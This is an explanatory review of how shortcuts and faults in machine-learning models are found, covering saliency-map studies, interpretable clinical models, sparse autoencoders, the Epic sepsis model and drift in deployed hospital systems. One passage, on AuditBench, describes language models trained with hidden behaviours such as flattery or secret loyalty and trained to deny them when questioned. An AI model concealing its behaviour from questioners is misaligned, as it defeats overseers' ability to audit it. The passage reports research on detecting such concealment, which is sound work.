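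One of the best-documented cases comes from Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019). *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* compared a deep neural network with an older kind of image classifier, called a Fisher vector classifier. Both were trained on a public collection of 9,963 photographs, and both scored well on horses. The paper's saliency maps, which it calls heatmaps, highlighted the horse and rider for the network but the lower left corner for the older model. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag in that corner, a line of text naming where the picture came from.

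Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the pattern they saw in the heatmaps by altering images. When they cut the tag out of horse photographs, the older model's evidence for a horse weakened sharply, while the network's prediction hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older model's prediction changed from car to horse.

But the network had a shortcut of its own. Its inputs had to be square, so the software padded the edges of each photograph. Around aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to treat blue edges as a sign of an aeroplane. People had inspected heatmaps for all twenty kinds of object without noticing this. Lapuschkin and colleagues found it only with a program called SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps for one kind of object and shows the groups to a person. For the older model, SpRAy divided the horse photographs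 into four groups: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding scenery, the source tag in upright photographs, and the source tag in wide photographs.

Specialists in explanation methods had therefore overlooked a shortcut that was visible in the heatmaps. A blue edge looks like sky, and a person has no particular reason to object when a network uses sky to recognise aeroplanes. Sorting the heatmaps into groups makes the search more systematic, but someone still has to judge whether each group shows a problem.

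### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help a reader who does not know what to look for. They planted a shortcut, which was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, in training images of hands, knees and dogs. In the hand X-rays, for example, the network estimated a patient's stage of development, and the tag appeared on the X-ray of every child who had not reached puberty. To check whether a network had learned the shortcut, the researchers added it to other images. They called the network faulty if this switched its answer to the class paired with the shortcut more than 85% of the time, and sound if every planted shortcut did so less than 10% of the time.

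The study compared saliency maps using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. When the faulty networks received hand X-rays with the tag, their maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal map that marked only the tag. Someone who already suspected that the networks relied on the tag could therefore have confirmed it. But the sound networks' maps of tagged X-rays also scored between 0.46 and 0.61 against the ideal map, even though those networks ignored the tag, so a reader who trusted the maps might have rejected a good network. The blurred background was hard to detect from the maps even for a reader who knew about it.

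No map can mark the tag if the reader examines only images without it. On such X-rays, three of the four mapping methods gave only weakly similar maps for faulty and sound networks, with similarity scores of 0.35 to 0.39, so the fault did leave some trace. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) builds on this kind of comparison and argues that some post-hoc explanations may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. But it compares networks that have the shortcut with networks that do not, and a hospital inspecting its only model has no sound copy to compare it with.

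Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Participants rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. Some, chosen at random, received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
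|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3, which suggests some unease, but no group rejected it. Only people who had both the warning and the concept test, TCAV, rated it below the midpoint. TCAV measures how much a model's predictions depend on a concept, such as stripes, that the user defines with examples. It gave few false alarms, but the user has to think of a concept before testing for it.

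These results are consistent with the success of the husky test. The students saw photographs that contained the snow, along with two mistakes that suggested the model was relying on it. Someone who inspects a new medical model may have neither advantage.

### Reading a model that conceals nothing

The people in the studies above all read post-hoc explanations. Freitas and Rudin recommend reading the model itself, which removes any doubt about whether the explanation is accurate. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this approach in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), which reports the Microsoft experiments on New York apartment prices. The four experiments had 3,800 crowd workers in all.

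The model was a linear formula, and each person was given a version with either two inputs or eight. The two-input version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a fixed amount. Some people saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the two versions gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all of them, so the groups differed mainly in how the researchers presented the model. Each person guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the apartment's price.

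People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing its predictions, so they had understood how it worked. But on ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-input version. Following it more closely could have improved their price estimates, since the model's were more accurate.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which made its price far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. A second experiment had the same result with prices scaled down to ordinary American levels, in case New York's prices had confused people.

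In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimate of each price before they saw the model, and the harm from seeing the formula disappeared. In the fourth, the harm returned, except among people who also saw a note that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the formula probably gave people too much to take in, so they overlooked what was unusual about the apartment.

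This result casts doubt on the idea that users will catch a model's errors simply because they can see how it works. But the participants were members of the public who were pricing apartments, and nobody had asked them to review the formula. The researchers had reviewed it and seen that it put an unreasonable value on extra bathrooms, so they invented an apartment with too many to use as a test. They remark that this would have been harder with a black box. Their success in finding the fault supports having experts read a model before deployment, as Freitas proposes. The participants tended to miss the fault while doing another job, so the study does not support leaving the task to users.

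Models also get harder to read as they grow. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) gave 1,000 people models of kinds that researchers usually consider readable. They asked them to work out what a model would predict for a given case, and how the prediction would change if the case changed slightly. People made more mistakes when a prediction took more arithmetic steps, which supports Lipton's warning that such models can be hard to follow. Someone who cannot trace a calculation correctly is unlikely to foresee where it will go wrong.

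### Clinicians who saw biased predictions

Under American guidance on medical software, developers should show the logic behind a prediction so that clinicians can review it. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised study in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this idea on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. For six of the patients, they also saw a model's predictions. The model was reasonably accurate for three of these patients and deliberately biased for the other three, with biases such as giving patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. About half of the clinicians also saw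 heatmaps.

| What clinicians saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 |
| Accurate model with heatmaps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 |

The clinicians were 73% accurate without a model. The biased model lowered their accuracy by eleven points, and heatmaps recovered about two of those points, which could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the heatmaps' effect runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the study does not rule out a modest benefit.

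The heatmaps showed obvious signs of bias. To build the model that was biased by age, the researchers had trained a network to estimate age from the X-ray and presented its output as a risk of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted bone, which becomes less dense with age, and left out the lungs. A clinician who asked what bone density has to do with pneumonia could have recognized the problem from the heatmap. Jabbour points out that the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it implies about the model, and these clinicians were busy diagnosing a patient.

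Other studies of medical decisions report similar difficulties. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, doctors were not significantly more likely to follow a recommendation when it came with an explanation. Several commented that the factors listed in the explanation seemed physiologically implausible, so some users do examine explanations critically. The same article cites a trial of a program for choosing psychiatric drugs, in which explanations did not protect users from deliberately poor advice.

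*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, by contrast, argues that saliency maps can help an expert tell a correct prediction from an incorrect one, even if they may not reliably reveal shortcuts. It cites an experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists who saw the maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions than those who saw only the model's output. The two findings are compatible, because a radiologist can check a shadow that a map marks on the lung, while working out that a model is estimating age takes a different kind of reasoning.

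Users may get more help from a warning about the case than from an explanation of the model. Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021) tested published medical models on unfamiliar data in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*. A lung-sound classifier's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 2.1% on recordings from a different stethoscope, and a skin-lesion classifier labelled every photograph of a face as a vascular lesion. The researchers used shift detectors to give each case a confidence score, which helped people in their user study disregard unreliable results. The note about bedrooms and bathrooms worked similarly. But such warnings apply only to cases that look unusual, and asthmatics with pneumonia did not look unusual.

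*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* points out that engineers want explanations for debugging, whereas clinicians want to know whether an output makes clinical sense. Its example seems to be Shah's model that used visits by a priest. Someone found that model's weakness by looking more closely at how it worked. As with the apartment formula, that person was studying the model, not treating a patient.

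### Looking inside a neural network

A person can't read a large network as they would read a price formula, but since about 2023 researchers have tried to translate its internal numbers into something readable. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number in the list usually responds to many unrelated things, so reading the numbers one at a time explains little. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained afterwards, that rewrites the list as a sum of features:

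x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) · vᵢ

Here x is the list of activations, b is a constant, vᵢ is a fixed pattern of activations that stands for feature i, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is present. Training penalises both errors in the sum and the total strength of the features, so only a few features are active at once. Ideally, each feature has a meaning a person can name, such as "female pronoun".

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such features to remove a shortcut. They measured how much a feature matters by setting it to zero and seeing how far the network's output moves:

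effect of feature i = output with fᵢ = 0 − normal output.

If switching off a feature lowers the score for "nurse" from 2.0 to 0.5, the feature's effect is −1.5. Networks have too many features to test one at a time, so Marks and colleagues estimated most effects from the slope of the output. In their method, SHIFT, a person looks at the most influential features and switches off those they judge irrelevant to the task.

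They tried it on a small language model, Pythia-70M, used to distinguish professors from nurses. In the training texts gender predicted the profession perfectly, so a classifier that had learned only gender would have made no mistakes. The test texts had a balanced mix of men and women in each profession. The table shows how often the classifier's answers matched the person's true profession, how often they matched the person's gender, and how accurate it was on the group it did worst on, such as male nurses.

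| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After a person removed features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removal and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |

The original model's answers matched gender more often than profession. After the person removed the irrelevant features, the edited model's answers matched gender only slightly more often than chance. Removing individual neurons instead of features worked less well, with only 75.5% of answers matching the profession.

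This is the best evidence so far that Freitas's idea can work for a neural network. The training labels could not separate profession from gender, and a method such as IRM would have had no second setting to compare. A person supplied the missing information by judging what the task was. But the network was tiny by current standards, and gender is one of the first things anyone would check in a classifier of professions. Marks and colleagues stress that the person does not need to know the shortcut in advance, but their experiment shows this only for a shortcut that people recognise on sight, unlike the blue edges around the aeroplanes.

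Their crowd workers also rated sparse features as much easier to interpret than neurons. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) treats this readability as the foundation for more advanced analysis of models. But a person can easily name a feature and still not notice that the network uses it wrongly.

### Searching for a hidden behaviour

Auditors of language models face the harder version of the task, in which nobody tells them what is wrong. Early audits of this kind used only a handful of models with planted faults, too few to show in general which methods work. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduced 56 such models. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model a thousand times the size of Pythia-70M. Each has one of fourteen hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country, and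 was also trained not to admit to it when asked.

The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. It audited each model sixteen times with each set of tools. In each audit, it questioned the model at length and then made ten guesses about the behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits.

The most useful tools did not examine or alter the network's internals. In the best one, a helper model wrote many varied openings for a text, and the audited model continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. This raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% among models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the milder training against confessing. These tools made almost no difference among models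 that had learned from example conversations. Sparse autoencoders helped little with any kind of model.

One likely reason is that the autoencoder tool showed the features that were active on fifty general prompts. Those prompts may never trigger a behaviour that appears only in particular circumstances, just as a saliency map cannot mark a tag that is not in the image. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce the right clue without improving the audit. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, sometimes it could not tell the clue from noise, and sometimes it failed to draw the conclusion from the evidence it had. Jabbour's clinicians had a similar problem with the highlighted bones. A more capable agent or a human expert might have done better, so these results are weak evidence of what the tools could achieve with other users.

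### When an interpretation meets new data

A description of a network is based on examples, so it can fail on new data for the same reasons as the network. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2024 case in which researchers used a language model's activations on chat conversations to identify a feature for refusing requests. The feature did not carry over when the same model received ordinary web text. More generally, the features that a sparse autoencoder finds depend on the data used to train it. Someone who used past data to identify and remove a harmful feature might therefore find that the feature did something else in deployment.

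Lee and colleagues give the example of translating "the doctor" from English into Spanish, which requires choosing a gender. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that one neuron is active whenever the network uses the masculine form. The neuron may represent "doctor", in which case the network is assigning gender by profession, or it may represent "male". Both readings fit all the past data, so the person inspecting the network now faces the puzzle of the green and grue emeralds.

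They nevertheless argue that interpretation could help evaluate models alongside test scores, if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if some test could prove it wrong, and reproducible if the same mechanism appears in repeated runs and in slightly different data. It is predictive if it identifies inputs on which the model will fail before anyone has seen it fail. Lee and colleagues think that many current interpretations of neural networks fall short of these standards. Switching off a supposed feature often changes several behaviours at once, or has the expected effect on one sentence but not on a similar one.

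Some of the older studies tested their claims better. To test the claim that a classifier recognised horses by their source tag, Lapuschkin and colleagues moved the tag to a car, and the result supported the claim. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues predicted from two coefficients that their formula would overprice an apartment with three bathrooms, and it did. Settling what the neuron in the translation example means would require giving the network a sentence about a man who is not a doctor, or about a woman who is a doctor. The training data contain no such sentences, so the inspector would have to write them.

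## What revealed the failures of deployed systems?

A hospital does not know whether the model it uses has a fault, unlike researchers who plant one to test inspection. Staff can find out from patients' outcomes, by checking the incoming data or by examining the model itself. Some hospital systems now have a long enough record to show which of these methods exposed their problems.

### The first Epic Sepsis Model

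Epic Systems released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes, and Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's health system and found an AUROC of 0.63.

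The patients had 38,455 hospital stays, and sepsis developed in 2,552 of them. Wong and colleagues counted a score of 6 or higher as an alert. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. It caught the other 843, so about 12% of its alerts were correct. Doctors had often recognised sepsis without it. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received antibiotics in time, so it could have improved treatment in about 7% of sepsis cases.

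The gap between 0.83 and 0.63 arose because Epic and the University of Michigan researchers measured different things, not because the model had aged. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic's developers identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the government's and left out scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, the study's senior researcher, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong. However, a hospital that wants an early warning needs the Michigan measure.

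The model also used antibiotics as an input. An order for antibiotics predicts sepsis very well in any hospital, because doctors give them when they suspect an infection. But a warning based on that order comes too late, because the doctor has already acted. Chest tubes in X-rays of collapsed lungs are a similar shortcut, since they too appear only after a doctor has acted.

An expert who read the model might have noticed the weakness. The first version was a penalised logistic regression, one of the simpler kinds of model, so under Rudin's definition it was a black box mainly because Epic owned it. Someone who saw antibiotic orders among the inputs would have had good reason to ask whether they came before or after the doctor suspected sepsis. Wong and colleagues instead exposed the weakness by testing the model, and their test worked because they had thought about when a prediction is useful.

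Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations in which the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and each hospital can train it further on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The old version kept running in the background, so they could compare the two on the same patients. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84.

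Epic also changed the inputs, the definition of sepsis and the training data, so the more complicated model may not be the reason for the improvement. The new version still performs differently across health systems. The table shows its results at each one when the alert threshold is set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | Score needed for an alert | AUROC | Alerts that were correct |
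|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 39% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 44% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 72% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 60% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

Michigan would miss many more cases if it used Emory's threshold of 37, because a score does not mean the same thing in both places. The model did best where more cases began in the emergency department. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to predict when it develops later, in patients already in hospital with complicated illnesses. The figures exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because Epic considers the early scores unreliable without one. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

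The alerts may have made the model look better than it was. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted those orders made it more likely that the alert would be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis was no more common after the new version arrived than before, which suggests that this effect was small. The opposite problem occurs when treatment prevents the predicted illness and makes a good warning look false.

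A silent run, in which clinicians don't see the model's scores, avoids this problem. For *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), Dutta, McMurry and colleagues ran the second version silently for almost six months at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group. The AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. Switching definitions could therefore change a hospital's measured AUROC by as much as 0.09, even with the same model and patients.

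Under the definition used to train the model, the AUROC was 0.89 for all patients but only 0.75 for those admitted from the emergency department. Two-thirds of all visits were by people who went home from the emergency department. Few of them had sepsis, and it is fairly easy to rank them below the sick patients. The AUROC also fell to 0.75 when the researchers counted only predictions made before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, which doctors often use when they suspect sepsis. It did not fall when they counted only predictions made before an order for cultures or antibiotics. In the four-system study, excluding everything after the earliest of these orders lowered the AUROC by only one to three points. The new version therefore seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions than the old one, though perhaps not everywhere.

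Hospitals can keep using a model after research has shown its weakness. In August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study, Epic reported that 95 organisations used the second version and more than 100 still used the first.

### Four systems after deployment

None of these studies followed a model for long enough to show how its performance changes over time. Dutta and colleagues found no drift in weekly scores, but they had less than six months of data. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four models for 18 to 24 months and compared their performance before deployment, in the first six months of use and afterwards. All four were used in one large healthcare organisation, which had not changed the models, their inputs or their alert thresholds.

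He measured ranking with the AUROC and calibration with the intercept (a) and slope (b) of the recalibration formula, which are 0 and 1 for a well-calibrated model. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. Each cell in the table gives the values before deployment, in the first six months and later.

| System | What it predicts | AUROC | Calibration slope |
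|---|---|---|---|
| A | Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B | Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C | A diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D | A bad outcome within 30 days of a scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

System A's intercept also fell, from 0.02 to −0.36. If the slope and intercept come from a single fit of the formula, a patient with a predicted risk of 80% had an actual risk of about 65%, and one with a predicted risk of 5% had a risk of about 8%. The ward team used System A's scores to decide which patients needed urgent attention, so they would have been relying on increasingly inaccurate risk estimates while the AUROC, which was 0.81 in the first six months, barely changed.

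Kopanitsa concludes that calibration worsened before discrimination, his term for a model's ability to rank patients. Comparing the two columns directly is misleading because a change of 0.1 means something different on each scale. It is fairer to compare which change could be distinguished from chance first. Systems A and B support his conclusion, because the 95% confidence intervals for the calibration slope before deployment and in the first six months do not overlap, while those for the AUROC do. In Systems C and D, the intervals overlap for both measures, so the order is unclear.

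System D does not fit the pattern well. Its AUROC fell by 0.07, the largest drop of the four, while its calibration slope declined the least. A hospital that monitored only calibration would have underestimated the problem. System D would also need a different remedy from System A, because recalibration could correct much of System A's error but cannot restore System D's ranking of patients.

During the silent run in Boston, Dutta and colleagues tracked the AUROC and a related measure each week but did not report weekly calibration. In the first six months of Kopanitsa's study, the AUROC of three systems fell by only 0.01. A check like Boston's, over the same length of time, could easily have missed the early decline in Systems A and B.

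### Missing and late data

Kopanitsa also recorded how often an input was missing when a model made its prediction, how late the data arrived and whether some inputs had become unavailable. None of these measurements requires knowing a patient's outcome. He then tested which changes were associated with a falling calibration slope. The table gives some of the results as standardised coefficients, where 0 means no relation and a more negative number means a stronger link with poor calibration.

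| Change | System A | System B | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More inputs missing | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Data arriving later | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| Inputs becoming unavailable | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Different patient demographics | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

Changes in patient demographics had almost no relation to calibration in any system. In Systems A and B, the inputs missing most often were recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and forms staff had not yet completed. A model that runs before a blood result arrives has less information about the same patient than one that runs afterwards. A shift detector that compared only the ages and sexes of old and new patients would have found little.

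The missing and late data appeared before the loss of calibration or alongside it. A rise in missing inputs is visible the same day, but the outcomes needed to check calibration arrived later. Hospital staff usually knew within three days whether a System A patient had gone to intensive care, but confirming sepsis for System B took three to 14 days, and a diagnosis for System C took two to eight weeks.

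Any two things that worsen steadily over two years will be correlated, so the link between missing data and poor calibration may not be causal. Kopanitsa's pooled analysis allows for the passage of time, and he also related missing data in one period to calibration in the next, but he presents the results only as associations. He worked backwards from stored records, so no one received a warning when it might have helped. He also doesn't report how many false alarms a hospital would have had if it had investigated every rise in missing data.

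The models may also have changed the outcomes. If staff acted on System A's warnings and kept patients out of intensive care, the model would appear to overestimate risk. Kopanitsa acknowledges this effect but does not model it. The frequency of each outcome varied little over the study, which suggests that prevented cases were not the main cause.

His study's most important limitation is that all four systems are anonymous and come from one organisation, so other researchers cannot test the same products elsewhere or find out what changed on the wards. He excluded models that were retrained often, so the results describe models that nobody maintained. The rate of decline may not apply to other hospitals, but the finding that a fixed model can deteriorate within a single institution is more likely to. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025), in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring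 and governance in healthcare*, cite a STAT News report that also suggested similar models, such as those for sepsis, can become no better than a coin toss after a few years.

### Would an alarm have gone off?

Hospitals that monitor a model must decide how large a decline should prompt action. In *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems*, Al-Horani and Tadesse (2026) propose a review if the AUROC falls by more than 5% or the calibration slope moves by more than 20%. Kopanitsa's figures allow a rough test of these limits, if the percentages are relative to pre-deployment values.

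In the first six months, no system would have crossed either limit. System A's slope had dropped by 13% and its AUROC by 1%. In the later period, System A's 30% drop in slope would have triggered a review, but its AUROC had fallen by just under 5%, which would not have. System D would have triggered one because its AUROC was down 8%, but not because of its slope. System B would have crossed both limits and System C neither. A hospital that tracked only one measure would therefore have missed either A or D. Monthly figures might have crossed a limit sooner than these averages, though they would also have varied more by chance.

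Al-Horani and Tadesse also recommend retraining every six to 12 months, regardless of the measures. That schedule would have covered all four systems. However, retraining would not have fixed the cause if laboratory results kept arriving later each month, and a model retrained on outcomes it had influenced could be worse than the old one. Al-Horani and Tadesse advise each hospital to adjust the limits to its own patients and tolerance for risk.

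### Faults that people found by chance

Owens and colleagues interviewed someone who had worked in the IT department of a medical institution where the laboratory system produced wrong results for six months. Nobody noticed until a researcher remarked that the data made no sense. Any model that used those results would have received wrong inputs. A simple daily comparison with the previous month's results might have caught the error, depending on how large it was.

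The table compares this case with the others.

| System | What changed or differed | Size of the problem | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's first sepsis model, Michigan, 2018–2019 | How researchers defined sepsis and when they counted a prediction as useful | AUROC of 0.63, against 0.76 to 0.83 from the developer | Outcomes |
| The same model, Michigan, April 2020 | The pandemic brought different patients | Not measured | Spurious alerts |
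| Systems A and B | More missing and late inputs | AUROC down by 0.04 and 0.05, slope down to about 0.7 | Outcomes, with missing data as an earlier sign |
| System D | Some inputs became unavailable | AUROC down by 0.07 | Outcomes, with unavailable inputs as an associated sign |
| Hospital laboratory system | Unknown | Wrong results for six months | A researcher who happened to look at the data |

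Nobody found the problem in any of these cases by examining how a model worked internally. This is weak evidence against that approach, because few people had the chance to try it. Epic's model was proprietary, and Kopanitsa analysed only the inputs and outputs of his four systems.

A doctor who knew that a sepsis model relied on fever could have predicted trouble in March 2020, before the first spurious alert, because COVID-19 also causes fever. Someone who could interpret System A would have known which missing inputs mattered most. But studying the model would not have revealed that laboratory results had begun to arrive late, because that change happened in the hospital. Freitas's argument is about the patterns inside a model, while much of the trouble in Kopanitsa's systems seems to have come from outside the model.

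### Who checks

These methods work only if someone uses them. Owens and colleagues interviewed 21 people who work on medical AI, including clinicians, computer scientists and legal experts. Nearly all knew that models deteriorate, and most could describe a specific failure. Almost all of these failures had been discovered by chance or through an improvised check. One senior official at a large academic hospital recalled that "about five years ago, we weren't monitoring anything". The official's colleagues had begun with a rule to check each model once a year.

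The researchers found no example of a well-funded, structured plan for maintaining models, even at large academic hospitals. They call this a responsibility vacuum. Developers, IT staff and clinicians all have some part in a model's use, but none is clearly responsible for checking it. Some hospitals do have dashboards that track shifts in a model's predictions. One interviewee said the predictions always drift, partly because people get more done on Mondays than on Fridays, so staff have to set limits that allow for ordinary variation.

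Owens and colleagues suggest that some institutions may prefer not to know, since they are not always liable for harm they did not know about. Such a motive is hard to establish from interviews. Participants spoke more directly about fearing they would be left behind if they slowed down to deal with known problems. The sample was small, and the researchers found participants partly through personal contacts, so the study cannot show how common any practice is.

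Evidence from a wider range of hospitals is consistent with theirs. Health systems commonly adopt sepsis prediction tools without validating them on their own patients, according to Wong and colleagues (2026), who cite a 2025 survey of American hospitals by Nong and colleagues. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) describe monitoring in radiology as often manual and reactive, with hospitals waiting for user complaints, reports of harm or an occasional audit.

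Luis and colleagues tested an automated alternative by simulating live use with stored chest X-rays from two British hospital trusts. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the software. Among other things, the software tracks how often readers accept an AI tool's findings. At one site, agreement rose over ten sessions in three months. The tool had not changed and the X-rays were randomly selected, so it had probably not become more accurate. The researchers suspect that the readers had begun to defer to it. A hospital that took rising agreement as a sign of a healthy model would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Kopanitsa similarly found that in Systems A and B, how often staff acknowledged or overrode alerts had little relation to calibration.

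The software used in the trial kept raw data for only 30 days, and the researchers extracted the second site's records after that period had passed, so they could report on the incoming images and the tools' predictions at only one site. A hospital that discovers a fault after six months, as in the laboratory case, would need much older records to find out when the fault began.

### What the rules require

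Regulators have begun to require monitoring. Al-Horani and Tadesse explain that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include most clinical ones, to manage risks continuously and monitor performance after a system goes on the market. These duties do not apply yet. An amendment has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the *National Law Review* reported in July 2026.

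In the United States, guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, stresses the importance of monitoring performance in use. Congress has not passed a law requiring independent audits of clinical AI, according to Al-Horani and Tadesse, although members have proposed several bills on oversight.

The FDA also lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, which sets out in advance how the manufacturer intends to modify a model and test each new version. This makes it easier to update a model that has begun to decline. But Al-Horani and Tadesse point out that such plans deal with changes the manufacturer can foresee, and work poorly for unpredictable changes in medical practice. All four of Kopanitsa's models declined without being modified, so a plan that covered only changes to the model would not have alerted anyone to the decline.

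## Can corrections for shift keep a model comprehensible?

When a hospital corrects a model whose performance has declined, the correction may invalidate the review by the people who read and approved the model. Freitas complained in 2014 that research on dataset shift ignored comprehensibility. The complaint also applies to the later tests of remedies in DomainBed and *WILDS*, which compared scores without having anyone read the corrected models. But remedies differ greatly in how they affect a comprehensible model, and some barely change it.

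### What each remedy changes

Of the corrections for shift, recalibration changes the model least. In an additive model such as the one for pneumonia, it stretches every curve by the same factor and moves the baseline. If it only multiplies everyone's odds by 2.25, a baseline risk of 10% rises to 20% and the curves stay the same. Doctors who have checked the curves don't need to check them again. Correcting for label shift also multiplies everyone's odds by a constant, so it leaves the curves unchanged too. Neither correction removes a bad pattern from the model, so asthma would still lower the predicted risk.

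Reweighting the training data can produce a different model. Suppose a decision tree can use only one symptom. Predictions based on fever are correct for 90% of patients under 65 and 60% of older patients. Predictions based on confusion are correct for 70% and 85%. In past data, where 80% of patients are under 65, fever gives the correct prediction 84% of the time and confusion 73%, so the training algorithm selects fever. On a ward where only 30% of patients are under 65, the figures are 69% and 80.5%, so training weighted to match that ward selects confusion.

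The new tree is as easy to read as the old one, but the doctors approved a question about fever, not one about confusion. In a larger tree, the answers to earlier questions determine which patients reach each later one, so a new question at the top can change everything below it. Retraining on recent data carries the same risk.

Even small changes in the training data can change which inputs a model uses. Guidotti and Ruggieri (2018), in *Assessing the Stability of Interpretable Models*, trained decision trees, rule sets and linear models on ten public datasets and checked whether models of the same kind used the same inputs each time. They trained each kind 50 times per dataset, in five rounds of ten, leaving out a different tenth of the cases each time within a round. Any two training sets in a round therefore shared eight-ninths of their cases. Linear models were the most consistent and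 decision trees the least, although the trees were more accurate. Two trees with different inputs may still make similar predictions if the inputs carry the same information, but a person reading them would see two different accounts of the problem.

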